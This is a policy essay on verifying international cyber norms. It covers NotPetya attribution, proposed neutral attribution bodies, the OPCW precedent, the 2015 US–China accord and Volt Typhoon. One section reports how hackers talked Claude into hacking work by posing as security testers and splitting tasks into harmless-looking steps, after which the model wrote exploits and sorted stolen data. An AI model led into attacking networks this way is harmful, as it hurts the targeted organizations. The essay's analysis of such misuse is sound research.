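The rules that states have accepted for cyberspace cover what governments do, not what weapons they hold, so inspectors have no weapons to count. Nor can an inspector settle the dispute when a Russian delegate calls an accusation fabricated. In 2021 all UN members endorsed the voluntary norms of 2015. *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, calls this agreement politically binding but concludes from experience since 2015 that agreement alone is not enough.

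To verify a rule on conduct, somebody has to prove that an act took place, who was responsible and that it broke the rule. If victims noticed 95 percent of destructive attacks, investigators traced 60 percent of those to a government, and other states agreed in 70 percent of the traced cases that the attack broke a rule (all invented figures), a government planning an attack would face about a 40 percent chance of an agreed finding against it. The chance would be much lower for operators who are only waiting inside a network, as in the port city, because the victim may never notice them. Tracing an attack to a state also assumes that somebody ordered it, which may not be true of an attack by AI agents.

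### The attack of June 27, 2017

On the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day in 2017, malware disabled computers at Ukrainian banks, newspapers and electricity companies and spread to networks abroad. Researchers called it NotPetya because it imitated a ransomware program named Petya. It displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but the attackers had no way to restore the files of anyone who paid.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) gives a detailed official account of the attack and charges six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Prosecutors allege that from April 2017 the officers tampered with updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies use to send tax information to the government. For a little over three hours on June 27, when computers looked for an update, the officers diverted them to a server in France, which delivered the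 malware. Once inside a network, the malware spread using stolen passwords or leaked exploits, including EternalBlue.

The malware reached Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, through its connection to another infected organization. Staff lost access to the cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. FedEx spent about $400 million recovering from the attack on a subsidiary, and an American drug maker spent more than $500 million. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). RFE/RL's *U.S. Blames Russia For 'Destructive' 2017 Cyberattack, Vows 'Consequences'* (2018) gives an estimate of more than $1.2 billion for the cost to companies. The losses of these three companies already add up to that much, so the real total was probably far higher, especially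 since the security firm ESET placed 80 percent of the damage in Ukraine.

### What the accusers published

Britain blamed the Russian military on February 15, 2018, 233 days after the attack, and the United States did the same within hours. Ukraine's security service had announced its own attribution about half a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times (2018).

The White House's four-sentence statement put the damage at "billions of dollars" and called the attack part of an effort to destabilize Ukraine, but offered no evidence. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* relied on an assessment by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Ministers also held the Kremlin itself responsible, citing the NCSC's high confidence and "the broader context", which they did not explain.

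The NCSC did publish some of its reasoning about the malware. According to Help Net Security's *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack*, it reported that the attackers had inserted the malware into legitimate Ukrainian software and had not designed it for decryption, so it was really a destructive weapon. Anyone with a copy of the malware could check that. The NCSC also mentioned, but did not list, "several indicators" of planning and technical skill, according to WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack*. Planning and skill narrow the list of suspects, but several states have both. Outsiders could not use any of these statements to check that the attackers worked for Russia.

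Dmitry Peskov, Vladimir Putin's spokesman, dismissed the British charge as groundless and part of a "Russophobic" campaign. Russia had already pointed out that the attack hit Russian companies too, and the victims did include the state oil company Rosneft. These losses are weak evidence of innocence, because malware built to spread can easily reach its makers' own country. But a neutral government that wanted to answer Peskov in February 2018 had little to cite except its trust in London and Washington.

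In the much more detailed indictment of October 2020, prosecutors named the six officers, gave their unit's street address, and listed the dates on which they altered the M.E.Doc updates. Prosecutors also stated which officers wrote parts of the malware and that several of them celebrated afterwards. Security researchers could check the account of the updates against the files themselves, but not the claims about authorship or the celebration, because the paragraphs on NotPetya do not explain how investigators learned of either.

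The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) says that British intelligence, Google, Facebook and others helped the investigators, so the missing sources may include both secret intelligence and account records. It also notes that the charges are only accusations. A defense lawyer could challenge them at trial, but Russia is unlikely to hand over its officers.

### How the episode compares with arms verification

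Verification should produce findings in time to respond, evidence that others can test, a judgment the parties accept, and a consequence for violations. The attribution of NotPetya did poorly on all four, though worse on some than on others.

Attribution comes after the damage, so it needs to arrive before the next attack. The prosecutors allege that the same GRU unit caused blackouts in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016, and disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on February 9, 2018, six days before Britain and the United States accused Russia of carrying out NotPetya. If either country had made its accusation within a month or two of NotPetya, Russia might at least have expected more serious consequences for the Olympic operation.

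However, attributing an attack quickly also has drawbacks. After the 2015 blackout, Ukraine's security service blamed Russia before the energy ministry had set up a commission to investigate. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study that Microsoft paid for, gives this as an example of a public accusation without clear evidence.

Outsiders could establish how the NotPetya malware worked and that its ransom demand was a sham, but they had to take the identity of the attackers on trust. Governments also keep their best satellite images secret in nuclear monitoring. But the INF Treaty gave both sides an inspection record that they had compiled together, and there was no such record for NotPetya.

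The parties that judged the attack were a victim's allies, some of them also victims, and later an American grand jury, which hears only the prosecution. A neutral judge would have had to decide which rule applied as well as who was responsible. Prosecutors say the intended targets included Ukrainian electricity companies, and targeting them would be a fairly clear breach of the 2015 norm on critical infrastructure. But an accused state could call the harm to a Pennsylvania hospital an accident, and accusers could reply that anyone who releases malware designed to spread should expect such harm. States also disagree about how to settle such disputes. A joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and a Shanghai institute found gaps between Chinese and American views on this.

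The White House promised "international" consequences. When asked what they would be, an official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves", according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). The unit allegedly kept working, and in October 2019 it defaced about 15,000 websites in Georgia. None of the later operations in the indictment did damage comparable to NotPetya's, which may reflect some restraint or only different aims.

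### Proposals for a neutral body

In 2016, Microsoft proposed an independent attribution organization modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. CyberScoop reported that the new organization's members would be technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and that they would publish their findings only in some cases. The purpose was verification. Microsoft's paper suggested that such a body could "validate whether norms are being adhered to", as quoted by SecurityWeek. Microsoft also anticipated that governments might not want to give an outside organization so much influence, according to Lawfare's *Microsoft Proposes an Independent Body for Making Attribution Judgments*. Microsoft's president, Smith (2017), later argued that norms would not matter if nobody could hold attackers accountable.

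Davis and colleagues proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium that would exclude governments altogether. They argued that states often refuse to publish their evidence, accuse others for political purposes, and as members would steer the organization away from their own operations. The consortium would have 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research institutes. Possible members include Microsoft and CrowdStrike from the United States, Kaspersky from Russia, and Huawei and ZTE from China.

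Only a victim could bring a case, because investigators would need access to the victim's computers. The Consortium would choose which cases to take, possibly by a minority vote, as at the US Supreme Court, where four of nine justices are enough. A team of usually fewer than ten would examine the evidence while the other members looked for mistakes. Members would analyze the evidence separately before comparing results, and would give less weight to clues that an attacker could easily fake. They would aim for consensus but publish majority and minority opinions if they disagreed. The parties concerned could respond before publication. The Consortium would publish every finding with a stated level of confidence and would not recommend punishment.

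Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* also proposes a non-governmental body. Outside experts would review its findings, and it would take only major cases, such as attacks on power, water, payment systems or the core of the internet. Government experts could contribute, but no government could veto a report. Microsoft and the Hewlett Foundation, a charity, later prepared to launch a nonprofit to name attackers. R Street Institute's *Microsoft, Hewlett Foundation preparing to launch nonprofit that calls out cyberattacks* quotes Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, who saw a demand for such a group because a government's accusation gets mixed up with trade, war and diplomacy.

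According to *Think tank proposes strengthening accountability, international cooperation through cyber deterrence strategy* (Beard, 2025), a Stimson Center report recommends a wider range of consequences for attackers and closer coordination among allies. Under that approach, governments would still decide who was guilty.

The Consortium would depend on its reputation, since no treaty would give it authority. If each finding had a 5 percent chance of naming the wrong culprit, and the errors were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance of at least one wrong finding in the first twenty. An accused state would cite that error for years. Publishing confidence levels and dissents would reduce the damage to the Consortium's reputation.

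Attackers would also try to cause such errors. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a Kaspersky researcher, called Microsoft's 2016 plan "a bit naive" because one state's hackers can leave evidence pointing to another's. The indictment alleges that the GRU unit sometimes did this by imitating the malware of the Lazarus Group, a North Korean team.

If the Consortium had existed in 2017, Maersk or a Ukrainian bank could have asked it to investigate NotPetya. With samples from victims in a dozen countries and the M.E.Doc update server, its experts could probably have shown within months that the attackers had prepared since April and intended to destroy data. They might also have linked the malware to earlier attacks on Ukraine. It would have been much harder to show that six particular officers had written it, or that anyone in Moscow had approved the operation. Davis and colleagues accept that some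 cases need government intelligence, and would have the Consortium say so when it could not reach a confident conclusion. It would be least likely to reach one about attacks by the most careful states.

### The chemical weapons precedent

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, already has a team that names attackers. Its member states created the team in 2018, after Russia vetoed a joint UN–OPCW inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

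The OPCW divides the work of proving a violation among separate bodies. A fact-finding mission determines whether somebody used chemical weapons. The Investigation and Identification Team then identifies who used them, and the member states, meeting in the OPCW's governing bodies, decide whether a country broke the treaty. The governments that accused Russia of the NotPetya attack did all of this themselves.

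In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) published the team's fifth report, on an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine near a hospital, injuring 35 people whom the team could name and affecting dozens more. It had reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, and measured the remains of the cylinder. It also used chemical analysis to test whether somebody had staged the scene, the equivalent of checking for a false flag. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than a criminal court's.

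The report is far easier to test than the White House's four sentences, but it came more than nine years after the attack. The team cannot compel anyone to provide evidence. Under Bashar al-Assad, Syria did not recognize the team's authority, and it cooperated with an investigation only after he fled in December 2024, according to Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack*. The published report omits individuals' names. Russia has blocked efforts in the UN Security Council to bring Syrian cases before the International Criminal Court.

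Still, unlike NotPetya's accusers, the team has blamed both a government and one of its enemies. By the count of SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, it has attributed six attacks to Assad's forces. It also blamed the Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2015, according to Arab News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Daesh for 2015 Syria attack*. The International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons (2026), a group of states, welcomed the team's fifth report and called the work impartial.

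This success depends partly on the weapon. A cylinder is hard to forge convincingly, and a helicopter needs a base to take off from, in this case Hama airbase. The rule is also simpler, because the treaty bans every use of chemical weapons, while the norms for cyberspace restrict only some attacks. Davis and colleagues rejected the OPCW as a model for their Consortium mainly because the OPCW is based on a treaty, and the United States had said it would not support a treaty on cyber weapons.

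### Who has to be convinced

Governments withhold evidence mainly to protect their sources, and a neutral body would not change that. If the United States learned about the GRU officers by reading their messages, publishing the messages would have shown the GRU which accounts to abandon. ORF America urges governments to provide clear evidence and justifications when they accuse another state. Doing so would build trust, but a government could lose the source it needs for the next case. A government could show the evidence privately to a few experts who could vouch for it, but other states would then have to trust the experts instead of the government. That is an improvement only if the experts have sometimes refused to confirm what they were shown.

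Davis and colleagues observe that many governments, perhaps most, also lack the skill to investigate an attack on their own. They have to rely on a more capable ally or a company, and may prefer to stay out of a dispute between the United States and Russia. The OPCW eases this problem by sending samples to designated laboratories, whose results all members can use. A similar pool of forensic laboratories for cyberattacks would be one of the less controversial parts of the OPCW's system to copy, since states would not have to agree on a treaty first.

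Defenders of attribution reply that it has improved greatly and that it doesn't need to convince the accused. They are right that it has improved. In 1986 a system administrator at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, needed months of work with telephone companies and the police to find the people in his network. Today an industry does such work, and its reports have become an important source of public evidence. But better tracing does not make secret evidence public, and the evidence published in 2018 fell short.

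The claim that the accused need not agree has good support from outside cyberspace. International investigators published detailed technical evidence that North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship in 2010 and that Russian units were involved in shooting down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014. Both governments denied the findings, but Davis and colleagues report a general consensus that they were credible.

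How much this helps depends on the agreement. In an agreement between two states, each needs to convince only itself that the other has cheated, and it can respond on the strength of secret evidence, as the superpowers could under SALT. A treaty with many parties needs evidence that governments without their own secret sources can assess. If a penalty requires the Security Council's approval, any permanent member can veto it however strong the evidence is, and several permanent members are among the most capable cyber powers.

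Investigators of cyberattacks have an advantage over the team in Syria because the accused state cannot keep them away from much of the evidence, which is on the victims' own computers or on rented servers in third countries. A treaty could therefore require every party to help trace attacks that pass through its territory, as the Russian concept proposes. If a country refused, outsiders could see that without intelligence sources. But the duty would often fall on a country that doesn't have the evidence of who ordered the attack. NotPetya came from a server in France, and French help might have revealed who rented it, but the evidence of who gave the order would have remained in Russia.

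## Private firms as monitors: the 2015 US–China accord on commercial hacking

In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to break into foreign companies' networks and copy their files to help a business compete. The accord still allows the same intrusion for other purposes, so whether a state has violated it depends on the state's reasons as well as its actions. Neither government could inspect the other's hackers. Most of the public evidence on whether China kept the accord comes from threat intelligence firms, which track hacking groups and report on them to customers or the public.

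### What Obama and Xi agreed

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the accord in Washington on 25 September. Its central pledge, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), is that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. To prove a violation, an accuser would have to show that hackers stole intellectual property, that a government ordered or knowingly supported the theft, and that the purpose was commercial.

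The accord did not cover ordinary espionage, even when the secrets belonged to a private defense contractor. *U.S. - China Cyber Agreement* (2015), which the American security company CrowdStrike published the same day, called the accord significant because China had for the first time recognized a difference between spying for the state and spying for industry. Xi's own wording made that difference less clear. In his interpreter's translation, recorded in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he promised that neither government would engage in online theft of intellectual property, but did not mention commercial advantage.

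Xi also told Obama that he could not guarantee the behavior of all 1.3 billion people in China. Obama accepted this and said he could not answer for every American either. An attack from China would therefore not be enough to show that the Chinese government had broken its word.

The accord had no inspection clause. Both governments promised timely answers to requests for information about malicious activity, and help with investigations as far as their own laws allowed. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review the process and use a hotline to deal with disputes about the requests. If the United States asked about a theft, Chinese officials would investigate and decide what to send back. Obama said the question was "are words followed by actions?" and that he would keep sanctions available.

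Suppose Chinese hackers copy the plans for a satellite navigation receiver from an American company. The theft is ordinary espionage if they give the plans to missile designers, but it breaks the accord if they give them to a Chinese company that makes receivers for tractors. The American company's computers would record the same malware, server and stolen files in both cases. The evidence that distinguishes the two cases is in China, in the exchanges between the hackers and the people who use the plans.

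### Eleven attempts in three weeks

CrowdStrike was the first to report a possible violation. According to Menn (2015), the firm's software had blocked attacks on five technology and two pharmaceutical companies since 26 September. Addady (2015) reported that the firm's timeline listed eleven attempts, the first before Xi had left the United States. CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch linked the hackers to the Chinese government partly through their servers and software. One of the programs, Derusbi, had been used in earlier attacks on a defense contractor and a health insurer.

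CrowdStrike inferred the hackers' purpose from the victims' line of business, arguing that breaking into such companies would mainly help someone steal trade secrets. A reply by the blogger emptywheel, *CloudStrike’s Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn’t Have Proof of Ongoing Chinese Economic Cyberattacks* (2015), pointed out that intelligence services have many reasons to hack technology companies. Chinese hackers had once broken into Google to spy on dissidents, for example. Drug makers may be security targets too, since a leaked 2009 US list of critical infrastructure included more than 25 pharmaceutical sites. And because CrowdStrike had stopped the attacks, nobody could see what the hackers would have taken or who would have received it.

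As the blog emptywheel observed, a commercial purpose is hard to prove. The first good evidence might be a copy of an American drug that a Chinese company sold years later, and even then the company might have obtained the formula some other way. CrowdStrike's findings did show that groups it associated with the Chinese government had kept trying to enter American companies, but three weeks may have been too short for a change of policy to reach them all. eWeek noted at the time that it was unclear how political decisions in China affected hacking operations. FireEye, a rival American firm, told Menn that it was premature to call the activity economic espionage.

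### FireEye's count of break-ins

The best-known evidence on compliance is FireEye's *Redline Drawn*, published in June 2016. It reviews activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye counted a compromise whenever a group gained remote entry to a victim's network. The data came from break-ins investigated by the company's Mandiant unit, networks FireEye monitored for customers, and its automated detection equipment.

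The analysts found 262 compromises, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. The number of active groups also fell. FireEye tracked some 60 to 70 in 2013, but saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

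The monthly chart shows how many compromises were active, so an intruder who stayed for six months would count six times. Either fewer break-ins or shorter stays would lower the figures. Late discovery would also make the most recent months look quieter than they were, because a company may call in investigators long after a break-in, as emptywheel pointed out. Mandiant put the median time from intrusion to discovery at 146 days for the cases it investigated in 2015. If that held in 2016, perhaps half the compromises that began early that year were still undiscovered when FireEye counted. But the true May 2016 figure would have to be about fifteen times the reported one to cancel the decline. Late discovery therefore probably explains only a small part of the decline, unless many intrusions were hidden so well that investigators never found them.

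FireEye's examples from after the accord show that the evidence seldom reveals a hacker's purpose. In the spring of 2016, three groups broke into the networks of four semiconductor firms, but FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group gathered files about navigational software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. FireEye acknowledged that such technology could equally serve military, security or economic ends, a "gray area" it could not resolve without seeing how the data was used.

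The count therefore includes every kind of hacking, against both public and private victims, and only one kind violates the accord. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that, in the view of private security executives and government advisers, China appeared to be abiding by its pledge. FireEye was more cautious, describing the accord as one point in a series of changes that had been under way for years.

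### What American officials found later

In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to hack American companies for commercial secrets, in *Findings of the Investigation into China's Acts, Policies, and Practices Related to Technology Transfer*. According to the report, Chinese state-owned companies could send formal requests to the country's intelligence services and give feedback on what they received. This account is the most useful part of the report for judging the hackers' purpose, because a company's network logs cannot show such exchanges. But the government withheld the underlying intelligence, and the report's main example, a state oil company that wanted information on American competitors, dated from before the accord.

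The investigation was also the legal basis for tariffs on Chinese goods, so the office had reason to present a strong case. In an update that November, the office said the hacking had continued. The same month Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the NSA, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the accord, but also that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. Both statements can be true, because a state that steals less often is still breaking a promise not to steal.

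In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with conducting a hacking campaign in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said the pair belonged to a group called APT10 and that the group had stolen data from more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies. The secretaries of state and homeland security said they were "concerned" that the campaign violated the 2015 commitments. China denied the charges.

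An earlier case shows how hard it is to prove every part of a violation in public. In 2017 prosecutors charged three men from a security company in Guangzhou with stealing from several businesses. The men allegedly took files on a satellite navigation product from the American company Trimble a few months after the accord. The files had obvious commercial value, but the indictment did not allege that the Chinese government had ordered or supported the theft.

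### Why the break-ins declined

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, so the accord cannot have started it, though it may have prolonged it. Reuters reported that the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, just before Xi's visit. FireEye thought somebody might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity during the summit. If so, the figures would probably have returned to their earlier level once Xi was home, but they stayed low through the following spring. This gives some support to the view that the accord helped keep them low.

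American pressure fits the start of the decline better. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies, the first such case against officials of any government. According to NDTV, Kevin Mandia, who became FireEye's chief executive in 2016, attributed the decline to those charges and to the embarrassment caused by his own firm's 2013 report on the officers' unit. He had an interest in crediting the report. In the late summer of 2015 Washington prepared sanctions against Chinese companies, and Chinese officials hurried to negotiate. The threat of sanctions helped produce the accord, so the effects of the two are almost impossible to separate.

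Xi was also reorganizing the military. Since 2012 he had been cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which may have stopped some army hackers from stealing secrets to sell. The most important change, a new force that combined the army's cyber units, came on 31 December 2015, after most of the decline. The reforms should have reduced all kinds of unauthorized hacking, while the accord should have reduced only commercial theft. Separate counts of unauthorized hacking and commercial theft would help distinguish these explanations, but FireEye did not publish any.

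The hackers may also have become harder to detect. CrowdStrike's *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* described Chinese intrusions in late 2017 as more selective. One attempt on a think tank seemed to be aimed at a single military research project. In April 2017 the accounting firm PwC and the defense company BAE Systems exposed APT10's campaign against companies that manage other companies' computer systems. An intruder who enters through such a provider can look like an ordinary administrator. The American charges date that campaign to about 2014, so it was under way while FireEye's figures fell.

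It seems most likely that the hacking really did decline, first under American pressure and Chinese reforms, and then for another year or two because of the accord. Better concealment probably explains some of the rest of the observed decline, but FireEye found no coordinated change in how the groups worked, and one group used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. Nobody outside the Chinese government has the evidence to say how much each cause contributed.

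### What security firms see, and whom they serve

A security firm can watch an intruder closely once he reaches a computer it protects. CrowdStrike's software runs on customers' machines and records the tools and commands that intruders use. The customers have agreed to this, so the firm avoids the difficulty a foreign inspector would face in trying to search a government's network. The firm also has many customers, so its analysts can recognize the same malware or server in attacks on unrelated companies.

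Which attacks a private security firm monitors depends on who pays it. Meyers (2024), a CrowdStrike executive, told the US Senate that the company defended parts of the federal government and eight of the ten largest financial firms. He also said that China had taken up an overwhelming share of his attention. FireEye told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2015) that much of the malicious activity against its clients came from groups with some government support. Such clients are mostly targets of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and American firms seldom name the United States or its allies as attackers. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021), in *A tale of two cybers*, found a related bias in commercial reports, which seldom cover attacks on activists and other groups that cannot afford the firms' services.

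For a rule against mass theft, partial coverage may be good enough. If a firm protects one in twenty of the companies a state attacks, and the state chooses its victims without regard to who protects them, the firm has about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one of ten break-ins and a more than 99 percent chance of seeing at least one of a hundred. A few stolen designs would rarely change the balance between two large economies, so the standard of adequate verification suits this rule better than it would suit a limit on exploits. But the firm would see only the break-ins and would have to infer their purpose.

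Security firms can publish more than intelligence agencies because their evidence comes from the victims' computers, so publishing it does not expose a spy. But publication can prompt hackers to change their tools. In one of FireEye's cases, a group that had used the same tools since 2009 developed replacements after a report exposed one of them in late 2014. Firms also usually withhold the victims' names, as CrowdStrike did in 2015, so outsiders often cannot check how the analysts inferred a motive.

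When a security firm publishes an alarming report, it also advertises its products. CrowdStrike (2026) subtitled its latest study of threats to technology companies *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build*, which is both a claim about motive and a sales argument. The claim may still be true. In October 2015, FireEye had as much to gain from an alarm as CrowdStrike, but it publicly urged caution. Rival firms with access to similar evidence are one of the few checks on such reports.

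Firms from other countries can fill some of the gaps. In 2015 the Russian company Kaspersky exposed a highly skilled hacking group that it called Equation. Kaspersky described the group's methods in detail but did not name the NSA. The Shadow Brokers later leaked the group's tools, presenting them as the NSA's. The United States has since banned Kaspersky's products, first from government computers and then from sale, citing the company's ties to Russia. Reuters reported in January 2026 that China had told its companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms. Both bans have a plausible security reason, because a program that can watch for intruders can also spy on its user. But the bans also mean that each side's security firms see fewer of the attacks on the other side.

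### Chinese accusations against the United States

China now publishes its own accusations. In January 2025 its national computer emergency team, CNCERT, said that an American intelligence agency had broken into a Chinese institute for advanced materials and a large technology company to steal trade secrets. This is close to the conduct that the 2015 accord forbids. But CNCERT's accusation, like CrowdStrike's, does not show that companies in the accused country received the stolen secrets. The United States has long said that it does not steal secrets to benefit its companies.

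Other Chinese accusations concern ordinary espionage or sabotage. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA agents as suspects in attacks during the Asian Winter Games and offered a reward for help in catching them. In October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long operation against the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. It said the attackers had first stolen data from employees' phones in 2022 and later used 42 cyber weapons. CNCERT published a technical account with dates and descriptions of the tools.

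Private Chinese firms also monitor hacking. In July 2025 QiAnXin, one of China's largest security companies, described a group called NightEagle that had attacked Chinese semiconductor makers and developers of AI and quantum technology. It placed the group in North America mainly because the group was active from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Beijing time. Working hours are real evidence, and FireEye uses them too, but a group can fake them by working at night. At most, they suggest a time zone, which is not enough to identify a government.

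Chinese firms depend on their government at least as much as American firms depend on theirs, and a Chinese firm that exposed a Chinese operation would take a serious risk. Chinese firms' reports are still the most likely public source on American hacking in China, because American firms have few sensors there and little reason to look. A third country could learn from both sets of reports, especially where a Chinese and an American firm describe the same malware. But it would again have to choose whom to trust about the purpose of an operation and whether a government ordered it.

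### AI developers and the GTG-1002 campaign

Companies that develop AI models have become another kind of monitor. When hackers use a model through the developer's service, their requests pass through the developer's computers. This lets the developer see an operation from the attacker's side, which a victim's security firm never does. The developer may learn before a break-in which targets the hackers have chosen, and may also learn what they ask the model to look for in stolen files.

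Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported the best-known case in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed the accounts and warned the organizations affected. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labeled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

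The hackers chose the targets and connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools. They told the model they worked for a legitimate security company testing a client's defenses, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

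Researchers objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing they could check. Its report had no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and malware samples, which security firms normally include so that other defenders can search their networks for them. It also did not explain how Anthropic had measured the 80 to 90 percent or linked the accounts to the Chinese state. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quoted specialists who doubted that hackers could get so much more out of the model than legitimate users did. Others suspected the report was marketing because it recommended AI for defense. Anthropic also had to correct the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

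These criticisms weaken the attribution and the estimate of autonomy more than the basic finding. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing misuse of its own product, and only the company had the full record of requests. That exclusive access also makes its account hard to verify. A rival with similar data can contradict a victim's security firm, but no other company could have seen what GTG-1002 asked Claude to do. An outside auditor with access to the logs could confirm the number of requests and the tasks, but that access would need limits because the logs also contain other customers' private work.

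Even with the logs, an auditor could not be sure of the hackers' purpose. An instruction to search a chemical company's files for a production process would be better evidence than anything CrowdStrike had in 2015. But the hackers lied to the model about who they were, and could also lie about what they wanted. Anthropic did not claim that the campaign was meant to help Chinese businesses, so its report does not establish a violation of the accord.

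In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic was the monitor, the alleged victim and a competitor of the accused. The commercial purpose was easier to infer than in a break-in, because the suspected users were companies that build rival products. Anthropic did not allege that the Chinese government had ordered the copying, and without that the conduct would fall outside the accord.

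A developer can monitor only the models it runs. In 2025 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malware that the Russian military hacking group APT28 had used against Ukraine. The malware sent requests to Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran the commands it returned. The requests went through the computers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models. But anyone can download Qwen. If APT28 had run it on a Russian government server, no outside company would have received the requests, and investigators would again have had only the evidence on the victims' computers.

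## Banning targets and effects: critical infrastructure and Volt Typhoon

Whether a theft broke the US–China accord on commercial hacking depended on why the hackers took the file, which outsiders could seldom establish. A rule that puts power stations off limits, or forbids malware that spreads by itself, looks easier to check, because a blackout is visible whatever the attacker wanted. UN members have a voluntary rule of this kind for critical infrastructure. Yet hackers whom the United States links to the Chinese state have spent years inside the networks of American utilities, apparently without breaking it.

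### The 2015 norm, phrase by phrase

Government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on the norm in June 2015. It was one that the United States had promoted, according to CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report*. The text is paragraph 13(f) of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015), and each phrase narrows what it covers:

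- "A State should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity": a government that helps private hackers can break the norm, but only if it knows what they are doing.
- "contrary to its obligations under international law": the norm adds no prohibition to existing law. In a war, an army may sometimes lawfully attack a power station that supplies enemy forces, and the norm would not stop it from using malware to do so.
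- "that intentionally damages critical infrastructure": this excludes accidental damage, which an accused state could claim in a case like NotPetya.
- "or otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure": this covers disruption that breaks nothing, such as locking a water company out of its pumps. It is unclear whether the disruption must also be intentional.
- "to provide services to the public": a generator that serves only a military base seems to fall outside the norm.

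The experts did not define critical infrastructure. Just Security had asked what would count even before the text was public. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), by a later group, lets each state decide for itself and gives examples, including energy, water, health care, education, finance, transport and elections. An attacker may therefore not know whether a target is protected, and a victim could add to its list after an attack. The 2015 report encouraged states to publish the categories they consider critical, but that too is voluntary.

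None of the phrases refers to breaking in. The operators in the port city could have spent eight months in the electricity company's network and installed their payload without damaging or impairing anything.

### Five years inside American networks

In May 2023 Microsoft and government agencies from the United States and its allies accused a group called Volt Typhoon of entering American infrastructure on behalf of the Chinese state. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies gave a much fuller account the following February in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The hackers had entered communications, energy, transport and water organizations, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. They had kept their access to some networks for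 at least five years.

Volt Typhoon's hackers usually got in through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device that faced the internet, and then looked for an administrator's password. They used it to copy the database of scrambled user passwords from the Windows network, and probably unscrambled these on their own computers. They could then log in as employees and use programs already on the machines, a practice called living off the land. They deleted selected logs. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when a login might have set off an alarm.

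In the port city, an investigator who found the payload would have known what it was for. Volt Typhoon avoided leaving malware of that kind. An intruder with the right password can often open a circuit breaker using the utility's own software, so there may be no weapon to find.

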